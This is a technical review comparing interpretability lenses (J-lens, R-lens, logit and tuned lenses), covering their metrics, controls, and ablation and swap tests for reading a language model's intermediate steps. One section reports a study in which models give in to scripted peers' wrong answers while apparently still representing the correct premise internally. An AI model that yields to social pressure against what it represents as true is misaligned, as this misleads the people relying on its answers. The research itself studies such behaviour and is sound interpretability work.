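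A correct answer still doesn't show that the model used the expected intermediate step. It may have memorized the combined fact, or it may add a direction for Frenchness to a direction for capital cities, as in Nanda's champagne example. Ni and Zou cite earlier research finding that models often resolve the intermediate of a two-hop question internally, but sometimes too late to use it for the second hop. They also cite a finding that models combine facts internally far more often when the intermediate is a country than when it is a year. A lens that scores poorly on questions with years might therefore be reading the model correctly. Strict filters may even make shortcuts more common, since the facts a model recalls best are the ones most likely to have been stated directly in its training data.

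One of Ni and Zou's controls shows how easily a model can skip the intermediate step. When their models answered alone, a score for the presence of the intermediate (defined below) was between 0.48 and 0.79. When a coordinator told each model to state a given answer regardless of what it believed, the score fell to 0.25 for one model and to between 0.00 and 0.04 for the other three, even though the original question and the model's earlier answer were still in the text. Ni and Zou conclude that finding the intermediate is informative, but that not finding it isn't evidence that the model has abandoned it. The drop is also evidence for the lens, because a lens that merely listed words associated with the question would have kept listing them.

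Requiring a correct answer can also throw out good cases. The main demonstration in *The Jacobian lens* is a French prompt that asks for the season after summer. Halfway up the network, the J-lens ranks "season" and "summer" near the top. But the model's most likely next token is "année" (year), at 67%, while the correct answer, "automne" (autumn), is at 2.3%. A filter for correct answers would remove this prompt even though the model seems to have understood what the question was about.

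The multilingual set also has a shortcut. In the Spanish example, the reference answer is the English translation of the word the model is about to output. Nanda expects the output directions for a word in two languages to be fairly similar, so a lens that detects the coming "pequeño" could rank "small" highly as a side effect. He adds that English tokens may have longer output vectors, which would rank them higher in any list of top scores. He still thinks the paper's evidence overall suggests that the model represents things in English by default. But a hit on this set is weaker evidence of an intermediate step than a hit on the Mars prompt.

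Intervening on the named step gives better evidence that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on these prompts, removing or swapping the step's J-lens direction changed the output more than removing or swapping the other lenses' directions for it.

### Right concept, wrong token

The test looks for one particular token, so it can miss a concept that the model represents. If a readout had "celebrity" and "famous" at the top, any reader could see what the passage about strangers with phones evokes, but the test would record a miss if the reference answer is "fame". The same word also becomes a different token when it has a capital letter or a leading space. On the French prompt, the display on *The Jacobian lens* tracks the fragment "autom" and gives its best rank as 999, while the whole token "automne" is fourth in the model's own output, so a score based on the fragment would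 have recorded a miss.

Choosing only single-token concepts limits some of this, but it leaves out most names and technical terms. Ni and Zou instead look for the first token of each substantial word in a name and keep the best rank. This lets them use a much wider range of countries, cities and universities, but it also credits the lens for fragments that fit many words. Barez and colleagues give the example of a readout that shows only "photo", which could stand for photoperiodism or many other things. Ni and Zou remove any token that two of the names in a question share. This catches the worst cases within a question, but a fragment may still belong to a word that isn't on their list.

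Accepting synonyms would reduce false misses, but each added word makes a chance hit more likely. The list of accepted words should therefore be complete before anyone sees the readouts, and any control word should have a list of the same length.

### The best of sixty layers

Taking the best rank over all layers gives chance many attempts. Suppose a lens ranks a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens at random, independently at each of 60 layers. The probability that a given word is in the top $k$ at least once is

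$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{150{,}000}\right)^{60}$$

An uninformative lens would recover only 0.4% of the intermediates at $k$ = 10, but about 33% at $k$ = 1,000. Its area score, with $k$ running to 1,000, would be about 0.05.

The same calculation gives about 0.02 with 23 fitted layers, as on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The poetry scores of 0.039 and 0.031 are not far above that, which supports the suspicion that neither lens found much.

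Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so real layers aren't independent and a real lens has fewer than 60 separate attempts. Real rankings also aren't random. The logit lens scored 0.003 on association, well below this estimate of chance, presumably because it ranked the reference words low at every layer. The rule can also favor the noisier of two lenses, because a lens whose lists change more between layers gets more separate attempts.

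Another problem, which Nanda raises, is that an intermediate is probably still in the residual stream in the later layers, where the logit lens works fairly well. If the J-lens finds Mars halfway through the network and the logit lens finds it near the end, both get full credit, and the score doesn't show the J-lens's advantage in earlier layers. This may be why the lead on multihop looked modest. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the advantage did depend strongly on depth. The J-lens gave the better rank for 59.5% of intermediates at its best layer, but only 15.8% in the early layers.

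The simplest remedy is to report pass@10 separately for each layer, as *R-Lens* does. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* counts every combination of layer and position at which the concept is in the top 10. On Qwen3-8B, the standard J-lens averaged 40.07 such combinations per prompt on the multilingual set and 4.70 on association. This count rewards a lens for showing a concept persistently, but longer prompts have more positions to count, so scores on different sets aren't comparable. The score also goes up if "Mars" appears at the word "color", where it would be a false alarm because nothing about a planet has appeared in the prompt yet.

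### Where the advantage comes from

Nanda also looked at which part of the J-lens produces its lead over the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues tested a version that counts only an activation's effect on the current position, which makes it more like the logit lens. They describe their variants' results as fairly consistent. Nanda reads the same results as showing that single-position versions only mildly outperform the logit lens, and he attributes the rest of the lead to later positions. His basketball example suggests why. The word is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but quite likely to appear soon afterwards, so a lens limited to the current position is less likely to rank it highly.

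He adds, however, that the single-position version reportedly gives better readouts than the logit lens in the middle layers, an advantage the any-layer rule would hide. It is therefore uncertain how much of the lead comes from later positions.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* provides a partial check on a different model by comparing the full J-lens with one fitted using only the effect on the current position. On the count of layers and positions described above, the restricted lens scored 20% lower on multihop prompts and 16% lower on multilingual ones. It scored 12% higher on typos and within 4% of the full version on the other three sets. If this holds more widely, later positions matter mostly for prompts that ask for a fact. The comparison doesn't include the logit lens, so it doesn't show how much of the J-lens's lead over that lens the restricted version keeps.

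### Subtracting a control

*Silent Dissent* fixes two of these problems. Ni and Zou ask whether a model that gives in to a wrong majority still represents the premise of its original answer. The model first completes a statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, Rome, and the model answers again. The intermediate concept is Spain, which nobody mentions. Ni and Zou look for it at the position where the second answer begins.

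They score each readout against a control:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell \in B}\big[\text{hit@}100_\ell(\text{target}) - \text{hit@}100_\ell(\text{control})\big]$$

A hit is 1 if the name is in the top 100 at layer $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is a band of layers. The control is the intermediate of another fact from the same category that the model also knows. If the target is a country, the control is another country that doesn't appear anywhere in the conversation. Ni and Zou chose the band and the categories using one group of facts, registered those choices, and then tested on facts with different intermediates.

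Averaging over a fixed band of layers keeps a lens from being judged only by the layer where it happens to do best. Subtracting the control removes any boost the lens gives to countries in general when the text is about countries. On the development data for Qwen3.5-4B, the control was in the top 100 between 2% and 5% of the time, whereas a single random name would be there less than 0.1% of the time. Taking the best-ranked of several words in a name explains a little of this gap, but the rest suggests that calculations with random rankings badly understate how often a wrong but related word ranks highly.

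In models that had given in, the J-lens scored 0.85 on Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 on Gemma-4-E4B. The logit lens scored 0.06, 0.00 and 0.05. On Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens scored only 0.03. These numbers depend a great deal on the cutoff:

| Model | J-lens, top 10 | J-lens, top 100 | J-lens, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
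| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

An investigator who read ten words per layer would have found the concept in only one of the four models, and rarely in that one. The score for Qwen3.5-4B drops from $k = 100$ to $k = 500$ because the control starts to get hits as well, whereas ordinary pass@k never falls as $k$ grows.

The cutoff also affects which lens wins. When Ni and Zou dropped it and compared the ranks of the target and the control directly, the J-lens kept its lead on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama. On Qwen3.6-27B the lead disappeared, and on Gemma the logit lens was slightly ahead. The logit lens ranked the right country above the control there too, but usually outside the top 100. That is a disadvantage for someone reading the lists, but it doesn't mean the logit lens failed to pick up the information.

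The choice of layer band needs as much care. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the rule selected layers where the J-lens had already beaten the logit lens by at least 0.25 on the development facts. Ni and Zou acknowledge that, for these models, the test shows only whether that lead survives when the model gives in. Under their earlier rule, the band for Qwen3.6-27B would have been a single layer near the output, where the two lenses barely differed. Gemma is a cleaner case because they chose its band without considering the logit lens and had predicted no difference. Even so, a fairer design would choose a separate band for each lens, using the same rule and development data.

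A control from the same category can't rule out every kind of spurious hit. When models gave in to their peers' wrong answer, the intermediate behind that answer also scored above the control, by 0.40 on Qwen3.5-4B. Ni and Zou attribute this to association with the answer rather than to the models working out their peers' reasoning, because in most of the categories the peers' answer fits many different intermediates. The Mars prompt has a similar weakness, because a model that is about to say "red" might activate Mars by association, and using Jupiter as the control wouldn't reveal this. It would help to add a prompt that leads to "red" by another route, such as a question about the color of a ripe tomato, and check that Mars doesn't appear in the readout.

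These prompts mostly test for misses. Pass@10 checks only whether the expected word is in the lens's top ten and ignores the other nine words. A lens that lists "Mars" with nine words about planets and colors scores the same as one that lists it with nine junk fragments, although only the first would be much use to someone who didn't already know the answer. Subtracting a control, the rate at which one particular unrelated word appears, adds a narrow check for false alarms. Without the control, a lens that put "Mars" in its top ten on every prompt in every language would get a perfect score on the question about the fourth planet.

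## Ablation and swap tests as the judge

When a lens lists "Mars", the activation lies partly along the lens's direction for Mars. The model may be using Mars to work out the planet's color, or it may be representing something that overlaps with that direction, such as planets in general, without using Mars. More lens readouts can't easily separate these cases, but changing the activation can. If replacing the Mars direction with Neptune's makes the model answer "blue", the later layers were relying on something along the Mars direction.

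In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on two tests of this kind.

### Removing a direction and swapping two

Each of these lenses assigns every vocabulary token a direction at every layer. A token's direction $v$ is its row of $W_U J_\ell$ for the J-lens, $W_U$ for the logit lens, and $W_U A_\ell$ for the tuned lens. These tests don't use the tuned lens's offset $b_\ell$, so they evaluate the directions rather than the whole readout.

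An ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

The rest of the network then runs on $h'$, and the KL divergence between the new output and the original one measures how much the direction mattered. On the multihop prompts, removing the intermediate's J-lens direction caused about twice the divergence that removing the logit or tuned lens's direction did. The paper's text describes removing the direction only at the position where the lens was applied, whereas the figure caption says all positions, apart from the target position in the poetry set. These are different tests, because attention can move a concept between positions, so anyone repeating the experiment should say which they ran. (The later comparison with the R-lens uses a similar ablation to examine early layers.)

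A swap exchanges one concept for another. Gurnee and colleagues put the directions for a source concept $s$ and a target concept $t$ side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. Its pseudoinverse gives the two coordinates $c_s$ and $c_t$ that best describe the activation in terms of those directions. They exchange the coordinates and leave everything outside the plane of the two directions alone, which works out as

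$$h' = h + \alpha\,(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ for an ordinary swap.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is", and suppose that at some layer and position the coordinates are 6 for France and 1 for China (the numbers are made up). The swap adds five times $v_\text{China}$ and subtracts five times $v_\text{France}$, which leaves France at 1 and China at 6. Gurnee and colleagues did this at every token position across a band of middle layers, and the model gave China's capital. The same edit made it give China's language and continent when the prompt asked for those. A double-strength swap, with $\alpha = 2$, would overshoot the exchange and leave France at −4 and China at 11.

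They ran 192 such trials, with countries, months, animals and number words. The answer changed to the target's in 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none of 48. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeats these tests on networks that run the same layers several times, and number swaps again failed in all 48 trials on both models.

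France appears in the capital-city prompt, so a harder test is to swap a concept the model has to infer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping spider for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts, with targets chosen at random from the same category, J-lens swaps produced the target's answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens swaps changed the answer substantially more often than logit-lens or tuned-lens swaps at all three model scales. The method needs one direction per concept, so names that span several tokens, such as Tchaikovsky, require a different construction.

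### The size of the edit

Twice the divergence could come from a larger edit rather than twice the causal importance. An ablation moves the activation by $|v\cdot h|/\lVert v\rVert$, which depends on how closely the lens's direction lines up with the activation. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's length, so an edit 1.4 times as long, in an equally important direction, would double it. The procedure Gurnee and colleagues describe for this comparison doesn't give the three lenses' edits the same length.

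Swaps have a related problem when a lens barely detects the source concept, because $c_s$ and $c_t$ are then nearly equal and the swap hardly changes the activation. A logit lens that can't find France in the middle layers will therefore lose the readout and swap tests for much the same reason, so the second loss adds less evidence than it seems to. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps mostly failed when the activation had a low cosine similarity with the source concept's direction before the edit, as it did for number words. Either the model handles small numbers without these directions, or the directions for number tokens don't match the ones it uses.

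A fair comparison of directions requires rescaling all the edits to the same length. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a different experiment, in which the model thought of something from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. They built a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations and subtracting a baseline. They then split each vector into a part made of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part put the target among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, although the remainder held about 93% of the vector's variance.

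A random direction of matched length shows how much damage comes from the size of an edit alone. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits a model's weights instead of its activations, reports that real edits succeed 30.82% of the time and random ones 3.13%. It uses one random draw per case, so the comparison doesn't show how much the control varies from draw to draw. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), a study of whether an operation carries over between sets of symbols, pairs each real edit with 32 random ones of identical length. If the real edit were no different from the random ones, it would beat all 32 about once in 33 times. The study also includes four edits that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself, to catch faults in the editing code.

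However, random directions are a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction barely overlaps with anything the model uses. The lens's direction for a real but unrelated word is a better control, and the direction for a word in the same category as the target is better still. Gurnee and colleagues used a same-category control with 63 descriptions that each implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. They asked the model to name a different member of the same category, and counted a failure when it named the implied concept instead. Removing the implied concept's direction from the earlier part of the range of layers where J-lens readouts make sense caused about five times as many failures. An equally large edit against a different concept in the category had a significantly smaller effect.

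KL divergence is also the less specific of the two measures, because it goes up whenever the output changes, including when the edit breaks the model. A flip to the right new answer is much less likely to happen by accident, but counting only flips misses partial success. In many of the failed swaps, the target's answer had moved up the ranking without reaching the top.

### Making the model say a word

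Gurnee and colleagues also swapped soccer for rugby when the model was about to name the sport it had in mind, and the model said "Rugby". This is weak evidence that it had been thinking of soccer. The J-lens finds directions that make the model more likely to say a word, so pushing along the rugby direction should produce "Rugby" whatever the model was doing before.

The spider prompt is better because the new answer is "6", not "ant". But the direction for spider might overlap with the direction for 8. If so, the swap would change the answer even if the model never used the spider. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only because it overlapped with the answer, both swaps should work at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took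 effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which is hard to explain by overlap alone.

On some prompts in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate, so flips on those prompts are weaker evidence for a separate intermediate step.

Arithmetic permits an even stricter test. The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 has intermediate values of 21 and 42 and a final answer of 49. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the answer 70 became much more likely, as it should if the model only has 7 left to add. When they replaced 21 with 63, the model favored 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Because both swaps inserted the same number, a general tendency to say "63", or any fixed association with it, can't explain both results.

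They also checked the order of the steps on Opus 4.5 with edits that don't use the lens. They took the average activation over prompts where an intermediate had one value, subtracted the average where it had another, and added the difference at a single layer. Edits to 21 changed the answer at around layer 71 (layers are again percentages of depth), and edits to 42 at around layer 79. Edits to 49 worked only in the last few layers. The J-lens had shown each number at these same depths, so the edits are independent evidence for its readout.

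### Directions that read well and intervene badly

A direction can be accurate enough for reading but too crude for editing. Suppose the model stores a concept with strength $a$ along a direction $u$, and the lens's direction $v$ has cosine similarity $\rho$ with it. Both directions have length 1, and nothing else in the activation overlaps with $v$. Then

$$\text{lens score} = \rho a, \qquad \text{concept left after ablation} = (1-\rho^2)\,a$$

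With $\rho = 0.5$, the score is half what a perfect direction would give, which may still put the word at the top of the list. But the ablation removes only $0.25a$ of the concept, leaving 75% in place, and shifts the activation by about $0.43a$ in unrelated directions. A stronger edit increases both the removal and the shift, so it may damage the model before it removes the concept. A readout can therefore be correct even if ablating its direction has little effect.

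The best version of the J-lens can also depend on the test. Gurnee and colleagues' default version was slightly better than the others at finding intermediates, but holding the attention patterns fixed could increase the effect of ablations. These differences are small.

### Comparisons from 2024 and 2025

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared lenses by intervention before the J-lens existed. It tested the logit and tuned lenses on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, comparing them mainly with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Linear probes are classifiers trained to detect a labelled property. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each activation with a few of them. The researchers chose ten topics, such as yoga and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts. They strengthened one topic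 in a method's readout, converted the edited readout back into an activation, and checked whether the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens. They plotted success against the length of the edit relative to the activation, so a method couldn't win just by making bigger edits.

The two lenses generally succeeded most often at a given edit size, although on Gemma 2 a dictionary trained with labels was competitive. The probes needed much larger edits to steer the model, even though they identified their topics with 100% accuracy on test data. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the probes' training data.

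They also had a language model rate whether the edited text still made sense, and checked its ratings against people's. Very strong edits made models repeat "yoga" over and over. When the text stayed within one point of its usual coherence score, the logit lens succeeded about half the time and the tuned lens about 60% of the time. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits.

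The tuned lens did well here but badly in the 2026 comparison, probably because the tests measure different things. Bhalla and colleagues counted a success when the model said the word. Directions that come from the output vocabulary have an advantage at that, and the tuned lens is trained to predict the output. Their results are useful for steering a model but are weak evidence of whether a lens can find an unspoken step like Mars.

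*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests for unspoken steps more directly. It doesn't include the logit or tuned lens, but its design would suit either. In one task, the model adds 17 and 25, which requires carrying a one. The researchers also run it on 30 + 47, which doesn't. They then copy only the features that supposedly represent the carry from the second run into the first. If those features represent the carry, the model should answer 32, which is 17 + 25 without the carried one. 32 isn't the correct answer to either sum, so an edit that just copied over the second answer would fail.

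The copied values also come from a real run of the model, so they avoid coordinates like −4 and 11. A lens test could likewise read the China coordinate from a prompt about China and write it into the prompt about France.

In another task, which uses multiple-choice science questions, Mueller and colleagues try to change the position of the chosen answer separately from its letter. The scores below are the percentage of position edits that had the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

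| What the edit replaces | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this variable | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Selected entries of the activation | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| The whole activation | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

The trained directions did best, and the sparse autoencoder's features were no better than the raw entries of the activation. The last row, where the whole activation is replaced, is a useful control for any lens test. It was right 74% of the time at Gemma's best layer without isolating anything, so a high score at one layer may not mean that a method has found the right direction.

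Scores for the carried one were lower, and even the trained directions reached only 37% on Gemma and 66% on Llama at their best layers. The method may have missed the carry, or the models may not add the way people learn to at school. Lens tests have the same ambiguity when we only presume that the model takes an intermediate step.

MIB also includes a model trained to use a known set of internal connections. One method edited each connection in turn and measured its exact effect on the output. Its ranking of the true connections scored 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Random rankings scored 0.44, and the best approximate method scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method suffered from using fewer examples, and add that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several. The second problem applies to lens ablations too, since removing one direction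 may do little if the model has the same information elsewhere.

### What a flipped answer says about the readout

A successful swap, with the controls above, supports the claim that the model was using something along the lens's direction to answer that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that the J-lens captures most of what the model uses on two-step questions. For 90 prompts, they built a vector for the intermediate concept by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They then swapped only the part of the vector made of J-lens directions, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance. The model's answer flipped in 61% of trials, about as often as with ordinary J-lens swaps (60%). Swapping the rest of the vector flipped the answer in 28% of trials, but only 6% when they also held the J-lens part fixed in later layers.

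A successful swap doesn't prove that the direction has the right label. If the model has a general direction for Frenchness, swapping France for China could change the answer in the same way, and "France" would be a slightly wrong label. Different directions can also have the same effect. Bhalla and colleagues found that edits based on the two lenses were nearly at right angles to edits based on sparse autoencoders, even when both kinds of edit made the model mention the same topic. Finally, the test covers only the swapped concept, not the rest of the readout.

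A failed swap is even harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's J-lens direction for another's. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks. A swap test using only the continuation task would have suggested that "Spanish" was a false alarm, even though it was a correct description that the model didn't need for that task.

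A swap can also fail because of the layers chosen. In the arithmetic example, swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, although the model can't get 21 without them. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the part of the activation that J-lens directions capture. But they made these swaps only in the upper half of the network, and the model may have finished that addition in earlier layers. Before recording a word as a false alarm, one should repeat the swap in earlier layers and on a question that can't be answered without the concept.

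## R-lens against J-lens: is an early layer empty, or is the lens blind?

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether J-lens readouts are noise in roughly the first third of a network because those layers hold nothing verbal or because the lens fails there. In August 2026, Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda changed one part of the method, called the result the R-lens, and got sensible words out of early layers. They concluded that the layers aren't empty. Their results are good evidence that the J-lens misses readable content, but weaker evidence that the model is already working towards its answer in those layers, because an early activation still closely resembles the token the model has just read.

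### Three rules for the backward pass

Both lenses get their matrices by backpropagation, which starts at the end of the network and multiplies in one local derivative per layer. Leaving out token positions, the J-lens is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[D_L D_{L-1}\cdots D_{\ell+1}\right]$$

where $D_k$ is the derivative of layer $k$'s output with respect to its input. The product for an early layer has the most factors, so errors have the most chances to build up. The R-lens replaces each $D_k$ with a coefficient $\tilde D_k$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing the credit for a network's output among its inputs. Three rules define the replacement.

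The LN-rule applies to normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length. Doubling the vector doesn't change the result, so an ordinary gradient has no component along the vector's own direction. The rule keeps that component by treating the divisor as a constant.

The identity-rule applies to the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. The rule treats that factor as a constant too.

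The half-rule applies to the feed-forward layers, where the network multiplies two branches together. If the branches have values 3 and 4, their product is 12. The derivatives with respect to the branches are 4 and 3 respectively, so multiplying each derivative by its branch's value and adding the results gives 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, twice the output. The rule halves both derivatives, which brings the sum back to 12.

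Together, the rules turn a normalization or feed-forward block $f$ (without constant offsets) into a linear map that reproduces the block's actual output at the point where one takes it:

$$\tilde D(x)\,x = f(x)$$

An ordinary derivative describes only the effect of a small change to $x$. Since a lens decodes a whole activation rather than a small change, relevance coefficients may suit it better. But the equation holds for one input at a time, and averaging over prompts removes that guarantee. The R-lens also leaves the attention calculation unchanged.

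The R-lens may lose one advantage of the J-lens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that Jacobians beat regression, the approach behind the tuned lens, because an infinitesimal nudge leaves the network's nonlinear parts unchanged. The J-lens should therefore show what is in the activation without adding associations that later layers would compute from it. The R-lens's coefficients are not derivatives, so this argument doesn't automatically apply to them.

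*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-lens uses the same model activations, unembedding and output vocabulary as the J-lens. It can therefore change which words stand out, especially in early layers, but it can't name anything that the J-lens has no token for. The model card for the released lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, lists matched pairs for eight models. Both lenses in a pair come from the same 25 prompts and the same forward pass, so any difference between them must come from the backward pass.

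### How much earlier the words appear

Blank and colleagues ran both lenses on the five prompt sets described earlier and averaged pass@10 across sets, first over all layers and then over only the first half. On both averages, the R-lens scored higher on every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, while a dense model uses all of its weights for every token.) The gain tended to grow with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, although the R-lens used there was the best of several variants.

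Averaging over layers rewards a lens for finding a concept early and continuing to show it, but doesn't count how many concepts the lens finds. The J-lens eventually shows most of these concepts, so Blank and colleagues recommend the R-lens more for following a computation through the layers than for detecting whether a concept is present. The two lenses might score about the same under the any-layer rule that Gurnee and colleagues used.

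Across models, the gain doesn't follow the number of layers, though it should if errors simply piled up with depth. Going by the settings in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B both have 32 layers, yet only the 9B model benefited, assuming the released models are the ones tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers and gained more than 27-billion-parameter models with over 60.

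The J-lens may fail in early layers for other reasons. Relevance rules remove some of the most variable terms from the gradient, so the R-lens may need fewer prompts to produce a stable estimate. If so, fitting the J-lens on a thousand prompts would close part of the gap, which is easy to check. It probably wouldn't close all of it, since Gurnee and colleagues fitted theirs on a thousand passages and still saw noise in early layers, though in different models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* attributes the noise to the many pairs of positions that barely affect each other, and proposes building the J-lens only from the pairs with the largest derivatives. The R-lens does not address that source of noise.

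Individual examples give a better idea of what the R-lens adds.

| Token where the lens is applied | Word in the readout | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "aganst" (a typo) | against | rank 1 at layer 4 | never |
| "sushi" | Japan | from layer 2 | from layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | from layer 4 | from layer 20 |
| "Verona" | Italy | rank 1 around layer 5 | outside the top 1,000 |

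On a prompt that briefly mentions Albert Einstein, the R-lens also had "physicists" in its top ten around layers 6 to 17, but the J-lens did not.

### Associations of the current token

All the words in the table are closely related to the token at which the lens found them. "Sushi" and "Japan" occur together so often in ordinary text that the model's input vector for "sushi" may already point partly towards "Japan". If so, the R-lens at layer 2 is reading something that was there before the model did any work on the question about a capital city. Some other early R-lens readouts look similar, such as "fifth" after "fourth" and the Chinese for "of color" after "color".

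This wouldn't make the readouts wrong, since a lens that shows "Japan" at "sushi" describes the activation correctly if the activation leans towards "Japan". But "early layers contain verbal content" can mean that they contain the word the model has just read and related words, which hardly anyone would dispute, or that they contain steps towards an answer. A blank J-lens readout has missed something an investigator would care about only if the claim is true in the second sense.

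A few easy controls would distinguish a simple association with the input word from something the model has computed. One could run the R-lens on "sushi" in a sentence about a birthday dinner and see whether "Japan" appears at the same layer and rank. One could also decode the input vector before any layer has acted on it. The basketball example is the most promising of the four, because "Jordan" is also a river and a country. If "basketball" appears at layer 4 for "Michael Jordan" but not for "River Jordan", the model must have combined the two tokens by then. Nanda's account of how models recall facts about Michael Jordan predicts something like this. The typo is also more than a simple association if the tokenizer splits "aganst" into pieces, because the model has to combine them to recognize the word.

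The most useful prompts are those where the current token means nothing by itself. A full stop or a line break doesn't suggest "fame" or "dog", so finding either concept there in an early layer would be hard to explain without some computation. Reporting the early-layer scores for the association and poetry sets separately would do more to settle the dispute than an average that also includes typos, where the concept is a corrected version of the token.

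*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) includes a suitable control. A vision adapter turns patches of an image into vectors that a language model can process like tokens. The test counts how often a lens ranks "dog" above "cat" on the dog patches of six dog pictures, then subtracts how often it does so on the cat patches of six cat pictures. In one model, the ordinary J-lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it often ranked "dog" above "cat" even on the cat patches. Without the cat pictures, this bias toward "dog" could have been mistaken for a correct readout.

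The result also shows that the J-lens can sometimes detect content in early layers. Training an adapter presumably pushes image content onto directions that affect the model's output, which are the directions the J-lens picks up. But the same test found no comparable early signal in three Qwen models. Even in the first model, the dog was in the patch, so the lens was again reading content from the input.

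### Fewer junk tokens

Blank and colleagues also counted "trash tokens", their term for readouts that seem meaningless, incoherent or unrelated to the prompt, such as rows of asterisks, the fragment "zinho" or half of the Chinese word for "awkward". The R-lens produced far fewer of them in early layers.

A clean list is easier to use, but coherence alone is weak evidence of accuracy. If a lens returned the current token and nine near-synonyms, it would score perfectly on coherence, but the reader would learn nothing from it. As a baseline, one could count the junk tokens among those whose input vectors are closest to the current token's. If the R-lens is no more coherent than this baseline, its coherence may come from the input.

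The count of junk tokens also depends on what the grader recognizes as meaningful. At layer 6 of one multihop prompt, the R-lens shows a Chinese phrase for "what is this?". A strict grader might call it junk because it is unrelated to the prompt's topic, but Blank and colleagues count it as meaningful structure. In his review, Nanda reports preliminary evidence from Qwen 3.6 27B that similar phrases play a causal role when the model processes ambiguous sentences. Graders should write down their rules in advance and grade the lists without knowing which lens produced them.

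### Ablations that include later layers

Interventions can show whether the model uses a direction in an early layer, regardless of how it got there. For 30 multihop questions, Blank and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate answer from the activation at the second-to-last token of the prompt. They tested directions from the R-lens, the J-lens and the logit lens, removing each either in the first half of the layers or in all of them. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the removal, and a small language model, GPT 5.4 nano, graded them. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell much more when they removed the R-lens's direction than when they removed either of the others.

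This is the best evidence that the R-lens finds something real, although the concern about unequal edit sizes still applies and the number of questions is small. It has two gaps as evidence about early layers.

The first half of the network includes layers where the J-lens already works. In a 60-layer model, the noisy first third ends around layer 20, but the early ablation continues to layer 30. The whole drop in accuracy could come from layers 20 to 30, where the R-lens may have a more accurate direction for a concept that both lenses can detect. The early half of the pass@10 comparison has the same problem. Repeating both tests on the first third alone would fix this.

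The two smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions. Removing R-lens directions from the first half of their layers did no more damage than removing the other directions. Yet in the larger of the two, the R-lens gave better readouts than the J-lens in those layers. For that model at least, better early readouts did not mean that the lens's directions mattered more to the answer.

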